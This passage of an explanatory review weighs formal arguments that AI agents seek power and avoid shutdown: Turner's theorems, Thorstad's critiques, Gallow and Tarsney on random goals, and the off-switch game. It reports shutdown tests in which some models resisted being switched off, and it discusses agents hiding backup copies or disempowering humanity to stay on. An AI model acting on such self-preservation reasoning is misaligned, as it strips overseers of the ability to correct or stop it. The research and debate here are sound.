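| γ = 0.4 | 10 | 14 |
| γ = 0.9 | 6 | 18 |

A very impatient agent compares only the rewards of off and A, so it shuts down in half of the assignments. A patient one shuts down only if off has the highest reward, which happens in a quarter of the assignments. If the room had 99 places, a patient enough agent would shut down in 1 percent of assignments.

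The core of the proof is a swap of rewards. If shutting down is best under an assignment, swapping the rewards of off and A lets the agent go right, stay at A and earn exactly what shutting down earned before the swap, while shutting down now earns less. Each assignment that favours shutdown therefore has its own partner that favours the room, so at least half of the assignments that favour either choice favour the room.

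Turner and colleagues call the full set of rearrangements an orbit. They write X ≥most Y if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements make X greater than Y as make Y greater than X. If we only have a belief about which rewards an agent is likely to have, we can rearrange that belief among the states and count in the same way. A belief that treats all states alike stays the same however we rearrange it, so if X ≥most Y, then X ≥ Y for that belief.

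One more definition is needed. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every visit distribution in F(s′) into one in F(s). The two main theorems, slightly simplified, are:

- **States with more options tend to have more power.** If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ) for every γ.
- **Keeping options open tends to be optimal.** Let P(s, a, γ) be the probability, given our beliefs about the rewards, that action a is optimal in state s. Suppose the visit distributions available after a contain a copy of those available after a′, and the agent can reach the states beyond each action only by taking it. Then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ) for every γ.

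In the fork example, swapping the labels of off and A turns "shut down and stay off" into "enter and stay at A". Going right therefore satisfies the conditions of both theorems.

Few realistic environments contain exact copies of this kind. Turner and colleagues have a more widely applicable result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the final states or cycles the agents reach, so only those need to match. These agents therefore tend to avoid any state they cannot leave if they could end up in several other states instead. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while a surviving player can still reach thousands of different endings. Most reward functions therefore favour survival, although most of them look nothing like the game's actual score.

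The action that gives an agent more power is not always more likely to be optimal, so the second theorem does not merely restate the first. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which one action has a power of 3/4 and another has 2/3, yet the less powerful action is optimal with probability 2/3. Seeking power there is usually a detour, because the other action leads more directly to the states where the agent's reward is probably highest.

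These results hold only when the environment is finite, the agent can observe all of it, and its policy is optimal. "Most" refers to a count that weights every rearrangement of the rewards equally, but Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others because designers try to specify good rewards. They do not claim to have proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power, and they say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking in their sense would disempower others, which is the question that matters most for takeover.

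### Agents that fall short of optimal

Nobody can compute an optimal policy for the real world, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to any AI system. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) set out to remove the assumption that agents are optimal in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They noticed that the swapping argument didn't really use this assumption. The argument instead needs agents to be retargetable, meaning that changing an agent's settings can change what it pursues.

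Let θ be the settings of some decision procedure, such as a reward function, and let f(X | θ) be the probability that the procedure produces an outcome in set X. A setting favours Y over X if f(Y | θ) > f(X | θ). The procedure is n-fold retargetable from X to Y if every setting that favours X has n rearrangements that favour Y, with no rearranged setting counted twice. An orbit is the set of all rearrangements of one setting. The theorem is that, if the procedure is n-fold retargetable, at least n times as many settings in each orbit favour Y as favour X. For the patient agent at the fork, we can swap the reward for being off with the reward at A, B or C, so n = 3, which matches the count of 18 to 6.

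The theorem covers agents that choose the best of a few random plans and agents that settle for anything good enough, but not an agent that shuts down regardless of its settings.

Turner and Tadepalli suspect that better training methods produce more retargetable agents. Their example is again *Montezuma's Revenge*, with rewards for the items a player holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a later room contains a sword. If an agent knows how to reach both but stays in the first room, it must value the key more, so swapping the two values makes it leave to get the sword. An older algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room under any such reward, so swapping the values could not make it leave. By this reasoning, the AI agents of 2022 failed to resist shutdown because they could not learn how, and greater ability would remove that protection.

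The tendency towards survival appears only when the settings determine which outcomes the agent aims for and the agent knows how to reach them. Suppose instead that the settings determine the reward for each move, and that only one of the five moves available at the start of the game, climbing down, avoids death. An agent that picks the move with the highest reward will then pick one of the other four, and die, in four fifths of the rearrangements.

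Turner and Tadepalli no longer require optimal behaviour, but they still count settings without estimating how likely each one is. They also need a link between rewards and goals, which their theorem does not establish. They speculate that different training rewards would give an advanced agent different internal goals, much as changing a person's reward circuitry would change their priorities.

### Goals that fit the training

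Designers do not choose rewards at random, and training rules out many goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask whether agents still tend to seek power when we count only the goals that training leaves open. They define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

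Their example is CoinRun, a game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit that training perfectly. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Now suppose an agent trained somewhere else comes to our fork for the first time. Its training didn't constrain the value of being off or of being at A, B or C, so all 24 assignments remain compatible with it. Krakovna and Kramar prove that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown, where n is the number of reachable places the agent can visit more than once, after discounting. A always counts towards n, and B and C count if γ is above 1/2. So n = 3 for an agent that patient, and at least three quarters of the compatible goals favour the room.

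This separates the agent's goal from its training reward, which neither earlier result fully did. But Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions they would like others to relax. The agent must learn a goal, and training must pick that goal at random from those compatible with its training. The agent must also be unable to reach any state it saw in training, and the shutdown state must be new to it. That last condition would fail if developers had trained the agent to accept being switched off in this way.

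Another assumption has a larger effect than it seems to. In this version the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, whereas Turner and colleagues let it collect that reward at every step. Krakovna and Kramar also require that no reward is negative. With γ = 0.9, this changes the count at our fork as follows:

| Rewards to assign | How often the agent collects the shutdown reward | Assignments that favour shutting down |
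|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Every step | 6 of 24 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Once | 0 of 24 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | Every step | 6 of 24 |
| −1, −2, −3, −4 | Once | 24 of 24 |

If an agent receives negative reward at every step while running and zero reward after shutdown, every reward assignment favours shutdown. The original theorem is robust to this, because adding the same amount to every reward does not change the agent's choice. The later theorem depends on what reward the modeller assigns to being off, and it isn't obvious which value fits a real AI system.

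### Useful power and catastrophic power

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) argues that none of this supports the conclusion people draw from it. He separates three claims: that power would help achieve many goals, that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. The first may be true, but the second goes further, and the third is much stronger still. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

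The best reply is that a reward function in these models already covers everything the agent cares about, including its scruples, at their proper weight. If gaining power is optimal under that function, the agent has no other reason to refrain. This closes the gap between the first two claims for an ideal reward-maximiser, but whether gaining power is optimal now depends on how much weight the function gives to those scruples.

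A rough calculation shows that whether an agent would disempower humanity to avoid shutdown can depend on how large a loss it counts that as. Suppose a patient agent (γ = 0.99) earns 4 points a step while running and 1 point a step when off, and people have a 1 percent chance of shutting it down at each step. Removing that chance is worth about 149 points to the agent. An agent that counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 points will therefore accept the risk of shutdown, while one that counts it as a loss of 100 will disempower humanity to remove the risk. The theorems do not show which of these agents we are likely to build.

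*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a chance at absolute or near-absolute power. People who consider robbing a bank have to worry about the police, but an AI system that could take over completely might leave no one able to stop or punish it. Thorstad would answer that most people also find world domination unappealing in itself, and AI systems might too.

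Thorstad also accuses Turner and colleagues of shifting the premise. They prove results about avoiding shutdown, which explain why an AI system already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why it would try. To explain that, they conjecture that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad finds little support for this in the theorems. An agent could keep its options open for a harmless purpose, such as saving the whales. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it could leave fewer agents to interact with.

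Avoiding shutdown is plausibly linked to takeover. If people control the off switch, an agent that wants to stay on has a reason to weaken their control, whatever else it wants. But it might also manage to stay on by hiding a backup copy or becoming too useful to switch off. Whether it would attempt takeover depends on what each option would require and how well it would work. The theorems include neither factor because they don't model people. This objection therefore holds against the current theorems, though a model that included people might answer it.

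### Dreamland

One of Thorstad's objections uses the counting argument to support the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave. Inside, the agent can move freely between harmless activities such as counting sheep. If we give our fork a Dreamland of five states, the best of the eight final states lies in Dreamland in five eighths of the assignments, so most rewards favour going there. With a big enough Dreamland, nearly all rewards favour it.

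Turner and colleagues could accept this, but then the danger seems easy to fix, since developers need only tell their AI systems about Dreamland. Or they could object that an intelligent agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them about equally. In that case, we can no longer predict what an agent will prefer by counting states, as the original argument did.

The second answer is better, and a defender can give a principled reason for it. Real goals usually depend on features of the world, such as how many diseases remain uncured or how much money is in an account. Five ways of counting sheep do not differ in any of those features, so they should count as one outcome, whereas outcomes outside Dreamland can differ in many of them. An agent that wants to cure cancer gains nothing by going to Dreamland, however large it is. Turner and Tadepalli move in this direction with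 *Montezuma's Revenge*, where they swap the values of items rather than those of individual screens.

If we adopt this repair and count states as different only when an agent's goal treats them differently, we first have to find out which features matter to the goals of real AI systems. That requires empirical study of trained systems, and the results might change the count a great deal.

### Whether the rearranged goals could have come about

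An agent acts on the goal it has, even if most rearrangements of that goal favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad calls facts about the rearranged goals "motivationally inert". He supposes the concern must be about luck: an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have had one of the rearranged goals, so if we train many agents, many will avoid shutdown.

Thorstad doubts that such goals could have arisen so easily. Suppose that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who enjoys robbery, but that doesn't mean Thorstad avoided being that person by luck. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates more rearrangements that favour crime but hardly changes the chance that he will commit a crime. He expects a superintelligent AI to have learned enough about morality to be in a similar position. He told GPT-4o, which was far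 from the best model available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It still refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research.

Krakovna and Kramar offer the best available reply. Their theorem counts only goals that fit the training, so it excludes those that training would have corrected. CoinRun also shows that an agent can do everything right in training and still learn the wrong goal. A conversation with GPT-4o is weak evidence on the other side, since it shows that the model can give the right answer, not that it would act on it with real power at stake. Still, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks at random among the goals that fit, and Thorstad objects that nobody has shown this.

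Turner has tried to replace the random choice of goals with a preference for simple ones. If a short program describes a goal that favours shutdown, a slightly longer one can describe a power-seeking goal by swapping two of the rewards. A training process that favours simplicity therefore can't rule out power-seeking goals. But their guaranteed minimum probability halves with every extra bit of program, so a swap that takes 20 bits reduces it by a factor of about a million. The true probability could be far higher, but this proof does not establish that.

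### Turner's change of mind

Turner has become a severe critic of how people use his theorems. He told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that very few objectives would avoid catastrophe if an AI system maximised them over outcomes. But two years later he described his summary of the theorems as correct in its narrow technical claims and practically irrelevant to alignment.

His main reason is that rewards play a different role in training than in the theorems. In the theorems, the reward function is the agent's goal. When developers train a neural network, they use rewards to set how strongly to reinforce what it just did, which need not produce a network whose goal is reward. Turner and Tadepalli had already conceded in a footnote that they were using "reward function" loosely to describe a trained agent's goals.

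Turner also came to regret focusing on optimal policies. Richard Ngo had argued early on that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and more like a cheat sheet than a skill. Turner defended the simplification at the time, but later wrote that ignoring Ngo on this had been a serious error.

Finally, Turner now distrusts counting arguments in general, including those in both of his papers, which he considers irrelevant. He endorses a comparison with ordinary machine learning, in which researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using only 992 examples. The network learned to add, even though almost every function that fits those examples gets most other sums wrong. Someone counting functions would have wrongly predicted that it would fail on new sums, because a count ignores how strongly training favours some functions over others.

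A defender can accept all of this and keep part of the argument. Addition has one obvious rule that covers both old and new cases, but the CoinRun training was consistent with two rules, and the network learned the one its designers did not want. So a bias in training can select a bad goal as well as a good one, though this gives no reason to think that most goals will be bad. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan to satisfy their own goals, and he considers the 2022 paper more applicable to realistic training. He worries about people deliberately turning AI models into agents and giving them large projects. But he rejects the idea that counting goals shows that training will produce dangerous ones by default.

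### The link the theorems support

The theorems are most useful for the fifth of Carlsmith's six premises, that power-seeking would grow until it disempowered humanity. They show that a capable planner with a lasting goal will often have a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a desire to survive. This weakens the common objection that people would simply switch off a misbehaving system. The theorems offer weaker support for the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, by showing that harmless-looking goals can favour keeping options open. They also give a possible reason why deployed systems would seek power on a damaging scale, which is the fourth premise, but they do not establish how often this would happen.

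How far real AI systems have this motive is an open question, as Clark acknowledges while defending a related argument. The closest evidence comes from shutdown tests. Thorstad (2026) examines one of these tests in a second paper, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

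This resistance resembles the behaviour in the theorems, but the models had been told to finish the problems and had not been told that accepting shutdown mattered more. When the researchers asked them to comply, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but stayed at 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its resistance to 2 percent. When researchers at Google DeepMind then explained to three leading models exactly how to allow the shutdown, the resistance disappeared.

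If a model had a settled goal that shutdown would frustrate, a clearer request should not so easily make it comply. Confusion about the instructions therefore explains these results better than a drive to survive. The tests do not rule out such a goal in other systems or when more is at stake. Thorstad notes that no model in the experiment was in a position to cause significant harm, let alone a catastrophe.

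## Power-seeking when an agent's goals are unknown

The theorems of Turner and colleagues describe an agent that collects a reward at every step. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) and *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) use a more general model. Their agent has a utility function, which gives a number to each possible outcome. It chooses the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by how likely each outcome is. Gallow and Tarsney both ask what we can predict about such an agent if we know nothing about its goals.

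### Drawing desires at random

Gallow responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who suggested in 2014 that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligent machine. Bostrom thinks such a machine could have almost any final goal, but would probably still protect itself and its goals, improve its own mind, develop technology and gather resources. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are a random draw from all possible desires.

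Sia's desires assign a number D(W) to every world W, where a world is a complete way things might turn out. If P(W) is the probability of W when she performs an act, then

expected utility of the act = sum over all worlds of P(W) × D(W)

Gallow makes three assumptions about the draw. First, we expect every world to satisfy Sia equally well. Second, her liking for a world is as likely to be above that average by a given amount as below it by the same amount. Third, knowing how much she likes one world doesn't help us predict how much she likes any other. It follows that if Sia faces a single choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either.

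Some biases appear when the agent has more acts to choose from or makes several choices in a row. We can measure them by assuming that D(W) follows the same bell curve for every world.

Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a certain outcome, another to an even gamble between two outcomes, and a third to an even gamble among three, and the acts share no outcomes. She picks the certain outcome about 38 percent of the time, the two-way gamble 32 percent and the three-way gamble 30 percent. The value she places on a gamble is an average of the random values she places on its outcomes. That average tends to be middling, so a gamble is less likely to be her favourite or least favourite act.

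The agent also tends to choose actions that leave it more options later. Suppose it is offered a different prize on each of five days, and the game ends when it takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, it waits on the first day 80 percent of the time.

Finally, Sia tends to keep her current desires. If she keeps them, she can later choose between a and b. If she changes them, she will certainly choose a. She could therefore end up in three worlds, and she changes her desires only if the world where she changes them is the one she likes best, so she keeps them two thirds of the time. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow's calculation doesn't need such a requirement, because Sia judges the change by the desires she has when she decides whether to make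 it.

### Why these biases are not a drive for power

Gallow does not think any of these tendencies amounts to seeking power over people. A world without humans might be more predictable, but the outcome of a plan to get rid of them depends on how they respond, so the plan could be a bigger gamble than leaving them alone. Their absence would not necessarily give Sia more choices either, since other agents often force us to make decisions. People might try to change her desires, but they might also help her satisfy them.

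A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with roulette, so Sia will probably play.

He also stresses that being more likely to do something is different from being likely to do it. People who pick a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but they rarely choose either. In the same way, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being at all likely to exterminate humanity.

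But his results are not very reassuring either. He proves that in a choice among n acts, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. If she had three options and one was to disempower humanity, the chance that she would choose it would be at least a quarter. This is compatible with Gallow's conclusion, since he denies only that catastrophe is the default, but few people would accept such a risk. The guaranteed minimum falls as she gets more options, and with eleven it is about 0.1 percent.

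### Whole plans and first moves

After Gallow posted an earlier draft online as *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), a reader named Jeremy Gillen suggested a richer example, in which an agent will make a million small changes to the world and can spend its first move on technology that makes all its later changes bigger. Gillen expected most agents with random goals to begin with the upgrade. Gallow replied that two of the biases he had described have opposite effects here. More plans may begin with the upgrade, but those plans may also leave more to chance, and he had no idea which effect would be larger. He was confident only that, given any two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either.

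Gillen answered that this compares the wrong things. Even if no plan is favoured over any other, the best plan could nearly always begin with the upgrade, and he thinks this is what instrumental convergence means. He also proposed removing both of Gallow's biases from the example by making everything predictable and giving the agent the same number of actions with or without the upgrade.

In a smaller example, a machine must choose between a weak motor, which moves an object 1 metre, and a strong one, which moves it 10. It will then push the object once, to the left or the right, so the object can end up in four places. On Gallow's assumptions, the machine is equally likely to prefer any of them, so it picks the strong motor half the time. But if it wants the object as far as possible in one direction, it will always pick the strong motor. Gallow's answer of one half depends on assuming that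 whether an agent likes one world tells us nothing about whether it likes a similar one. Other readers of the draft objected to this assumption, and they seem right, because an agent that wants more of something usually likes two similar amounts about equally. Such goals make greater reach more useful than Gallow's sampling suggests.

### Three grades of convergence

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions about the draw. His agent faces a decision tree, a diagram in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and which has at least three possible final outcomes. A plan for moving through the tree gives the agent a lottery, which is a list of the outcomes' probabilities. Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a distribution that meets three conditions:

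- **Symmetry:** swapping the utilities of any outcomes gives an equally likely utility function.
- **Regularity:** the distribution rules out no range of utility functions in advance.
- **Non-uniformity:** the agent has no chance of being indifferent among all the outcomes.

He then defines three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose an agent must choose between two positions in a tree, one of which ranks higher by some measure, such as power. The measure is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher-ranked one with probability 1. This must hold for every such choice and every distribution that meets the three conditions.

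Tarsney thinks of power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, and defines four versions of it:

| Notion of power | When position X gives more power than position Y | Highest grade it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | Strict |
| Interiority | Every lottery in Y lies inside X's range, away from its edge | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | X includes Y's lotteries, and others too, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
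| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries lie inside X's range once we relabel the outcomes | Strict |

### An example with three outcomes

Suppose a town will build a park, a library or a school on an empty plot, and each is equally likely if an AI agent does nothing. We can write this lottery as (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

Inclusion applies if the agent gains one extra option, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), which favours the park. An agent that likes the park more than the average of the other two will use it. Any other agent can ignore it and be no worse off. If we draw each utility independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, half of all agents want the option and the other half are indifferent to having it. If the indifferent agents toss a coin, 75 percent of all agents choose the more powerful position. This convergence is strict but not absolute.

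Now suppose the agent can raise the chance of any building it chooses to 2/3, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. It can also randomise among these options, so its range extends in every direction around (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). This is interiority, and it makes the stronger position better for every agent that has any preference. The best lottery in the weaker position lies inside the stronger position's range, so the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and still be within that range. The new lottery has a higher expected utility.

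An agent will also take risks to gain power of this kind. If its utilities for the three buildings are 1, 1/2 and 0, doing nothing is worth 1/2 to it and the stronger position is worth 3/4, so it will accept up to a one-in-three risk of getting its least favourite building for a chance at the stronger position.

Permuted inclusion is meant to compare positions that give influence over different outcomes. Suppose position Y offers only (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while X offers (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the park and the library turns Y's lottery into one of X's, so X counts as giving more power. But an agent that prefers the park to the library will choose Y, and one that prefers the library will choose X. X's extra option helps only agents that would have chosen X without it, so a random agent is equally likely to choose either position.

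### Choices that power cannot rank

Real options usually involve trade-offs, so one option seldom includes everything another offers. Tarsney proves that no ranking covering every pair of positions can solve this problem, because any such ranking will predict the wrong choice for some pair under some distribution of goals.

We can adapt his proof to the empty plot. One position gives the agent a veto, so that it can rule out one building and leave the other two with a probability of 1/2 each. The other gives it a boost, so that it can raise one building's probability to 3/5 and leave the others with 1/5 each. Which is better depends on how the agent feels about its second choice:

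| Utilities of best, middle and worst building | Value of the veto | Value of the boost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Veto |
| 1, 1/3, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Either |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Boost |

An agent that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants the best chance of the one good outcome. If we draw utilities independently and uniformly, two thirds of agents choose the veto. But a distribution in which nearly all agents are hard to please also satisfies Tarsney's three conditions, and under it nearly all agents choose the boost. We therefore need to know something about a random agent's goals to say which position it will probably prefer.

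A numerical score for power does not help. Tarsney considers measuring power as the highest probability with which an agent can make an event happen, such as "park or library", averaged over all possible events. The veto scores 0.69 on this measure and the boost 0.65, yet agents that are hard to please still choose the boost.

### When absolute power is available

The difficulty nearly disappears for an agent that could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent, whether easy or hard to please, could be in a better position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because slightly changing the available lotteries only slightly changes their expected utility.

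How much an agent would risk for absolute power depends on what it already has. The agent with utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 would accept up to a 50 percent risk of its worst outcome if the alternative were doing nothing. If it already had a 95 percent chance of its favourite building and a 5 percent chance of its least favourite, it would accept a risk of only up to 5 percent. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict little in a world of many rival powers, where nobody can come close to absolute power and trying is dangerous. His argument is most useful for scenarios where one AI system could plausibly gain absolute power, though whether such scenarios are realistic is a separate question.

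An agent can have absolute power in this sense without disempowering anyone. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want the same toppings but would each accept whatever anyone else suggested. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and will not give way, power is at least partly a contest. That is probably the case that matters for takeover, but his theorems do not model it.

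### What Gallow and Tarsney agree on

Both philosophers accept that we can predict something about an agent without knowing its goals, and that such agents tend to prefer keeping more choices open, other things being equal. Both also think the prediction depends on the decision the agent faces. Neither claims to have shown that a superintelligent AI would probably disempower humanity, and neither assumes that real AI systems will have random goals.

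Tarsney and Gallow disagree about survival. Tarsney reasons that a dead agent can do nothing, while a living one could usually get the same lottery by choosing to do nothing, so survival offers at least as many lotteries as death. This works only if the outcomes do not record whether the agent is alive. Gallow argues that they should record such things, because an agent might care about them. On his approach, dying is a different outcome from surviving and doing nothing, and the agent might prefer it.

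These approaches can give very different probabilities. Suppose Sia can play or decline one round of Russian roulette, and ten futures are possible if she declines or survives. If she cares only about which future she gets or whether she dies, she declines unless death is her favourite of the eleven outcomes, so she is 91 percent likely to decline. If she may also care whether she played, and we draw those desires independently as Gallow does, the probability falls to about 62 percent.

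For most of the goals people worry about, 91 percent seems closer to the truth, because an agent that wants to cure cancer has no reason to value the same cure very differently after a game of roulette. But Gallow's approach is better for an agent that has scruples about how it achieves its goals. Anyone who leaves the agent's own conduct out of a model's outcomes is assuming that the agent has no such scruples.

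### Does ignorance make goals equally likely?

Tarsney's symmetry condition is meant to express ignorance. If we have no idea what an agent wants, we have no reason to think it prefers the park to the library. But developers choose how an AI is trained, so its goals are not drawn at random from all conceivable goals. Gallow concedes that if people train Sia for a task, she may well be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other desire. One reader of his 2023 draft argued that the only non-arbitrary way to assign probabilities to goals is to ask how often actual training produces them. Gallow told another reader that he had picked the most natural distribution he could, to be charitable to the instrumental convergence thesis, and that anyone who disliked it should suggest another.

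Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the whole approach. They argue that we can treat the six faces of a die as equally likely only because people make dice to behave that way. If we treated all the orientations of a falling die as equally likely, we would expect it to come to rest on a corner. They also cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who searched for neural networks that fit their training data but failed on new data. Goldstein's team found many close to the network that ordinary training produces, but training avoided them and produced a network that got 98.5 percent of new cases right.

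Another problem, familiar from Thorstad's Dreamland, is that we cannot work out from ignorance alone how to divide up the possibilities. A 2026 forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, makes the same point with a puzzle about drawing a random line across a circle with an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on how the line is picked.

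A commenter replied that the exact method hardly matters, since goals friendly to humans would be a tiny fraction of the total under almost any method. The post's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet natural selection has repeatedly produced legs. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that selects just as reliably for AI systems that leave us alone. The author still accepts that counting gives some evidence, but the evidence is weaker the less the counting method resembles how developers actually train these systems. This seems right, and Carlsmith takes a similar view. He thinks counting might justify worry in someone who knows nothing about the biases of training, but direct evidence about those biases could outweigh it.

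The objection most affects Tarsney's results on permuted inclusion and permuted interiority, because they depend on symmetry. In the example where X gives more power than Y, if developers trained agents so that nine in ten preferred the park to the library, nine in ten would choose Y. The proof for interiority does not use symmetry, so an agent will want more power of that kind however developers train it, as long as it prefers some outcomes to others and does not mind how it gets them. Inclusion does not need symmetry either, although training might rule out the goals for which the extra options are useful.

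Developers could therefore try to make an agent care about how it gains power. Tarsney acknowledges that a strong enough aversion to seeking power would prevent even interiority from being absolutely convergent. He suggests that if we don't know an agent's goals, we should consider an aversion to power no more likely than an attraction to it. Developers know more than this, because they can penalise attempts to gain power during training. But they can penalise only the attempts they see, and an aversion learned from small cases might not outweigh the attraction of near-absolute power.

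## The off-switch game and its variants

Developers who penalise an AI system for seeking power are working against an incentive, which they might be able to remove by changing the system's goal. A system that is trying to serve someone, and knows it may have misunderstood what they want, has a reason to let them stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this idea as a small mathematical game, and other researchers have since checked how much of its conclusion holds when the assumptions change.

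### The original game

A robot is considering an action that affects a human, such as booking a hotel. The action is worth U to the human, who knows U. The robot doesn't know U, but it has beliefs about how likely each value is. Its only goal is to do what is best for the human, so both players always receive the same payoff.

The robot moves first. It can act immediately, which includes any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the off switch. It can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Or it can switch itself off.

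| Robot's move | Payoff if the human would allow the action | Payoff if the human would press the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is larger. That is never less than the robot would get by acting or by switching itself off, and the same holds for the averages:

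average of max(U, 0) ≥ max(average of U, 0)

So waiting is never a mistake. If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives.

Suppose the robot gives the action a 0.6 chance of being worth +10 and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it would do harm. Even if the robot is 99 percent sure the action is good, waiting is worth slightly more than acting (9.9 versus 9.8).

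The robot waits because the human's decision gives it information about the action's value, U. If a coin flip determined whether the robot was switched off, waiting would be worth only 1 and the robot would do better to act. A robot that is certain about U can't learn anything from the human, so it gains nothing by waiting, and it loses something if the human might make a mistake.

### Human error

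Let e be the chance that the human makes the wrong decision. In the same example, waiting is now worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting beats acting only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the possible gain and loss are the same size and the robot thinks the action is probably good, it will wait only for a human who is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. For example, a robot that is 95 percent confident won't wait for a human who errs 10 percent of the time.

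Sometimes a machine should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. But in the off-switch game, the incentive to wait for a human's decision shrinks as the machine grows more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

"The Off-Switch Game" assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and β measures how error-prone the human is. If β is 10, the human makes the wrong decision about 27 percent of the time when the action is worth +10 or −10, but less than 0.01 percent of the time when it is worth +100 or −100. People may make fewer mistakes about hotels when more is at stake. This is less plausible for a plan to change the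 climate, where the stakes are higher but the question is also much harder.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting over the next best move is

σ² × S − |μ| × C

Here S is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with U, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot gains more from waiting when it is very uncertain about U and when the human's decisions depend closely on U.

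Designers can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled a robot serving a population of customers and found that extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful to them. Its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed the bell curve and the formula for human error. They proved that the robot's best move depends on only five numbers, whatever its beliefs look like. These are the probability p that the action is good, the average gain G if it is good, the average loss L if it is bad, the probability r that the human allows a good action, and the probability q that the human blocks a bad one. Waiting beats acting if

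(1 − p) × q × L > p × (1 − r) × G

That is, the harm the human prevents must exceed the good the human blocks.

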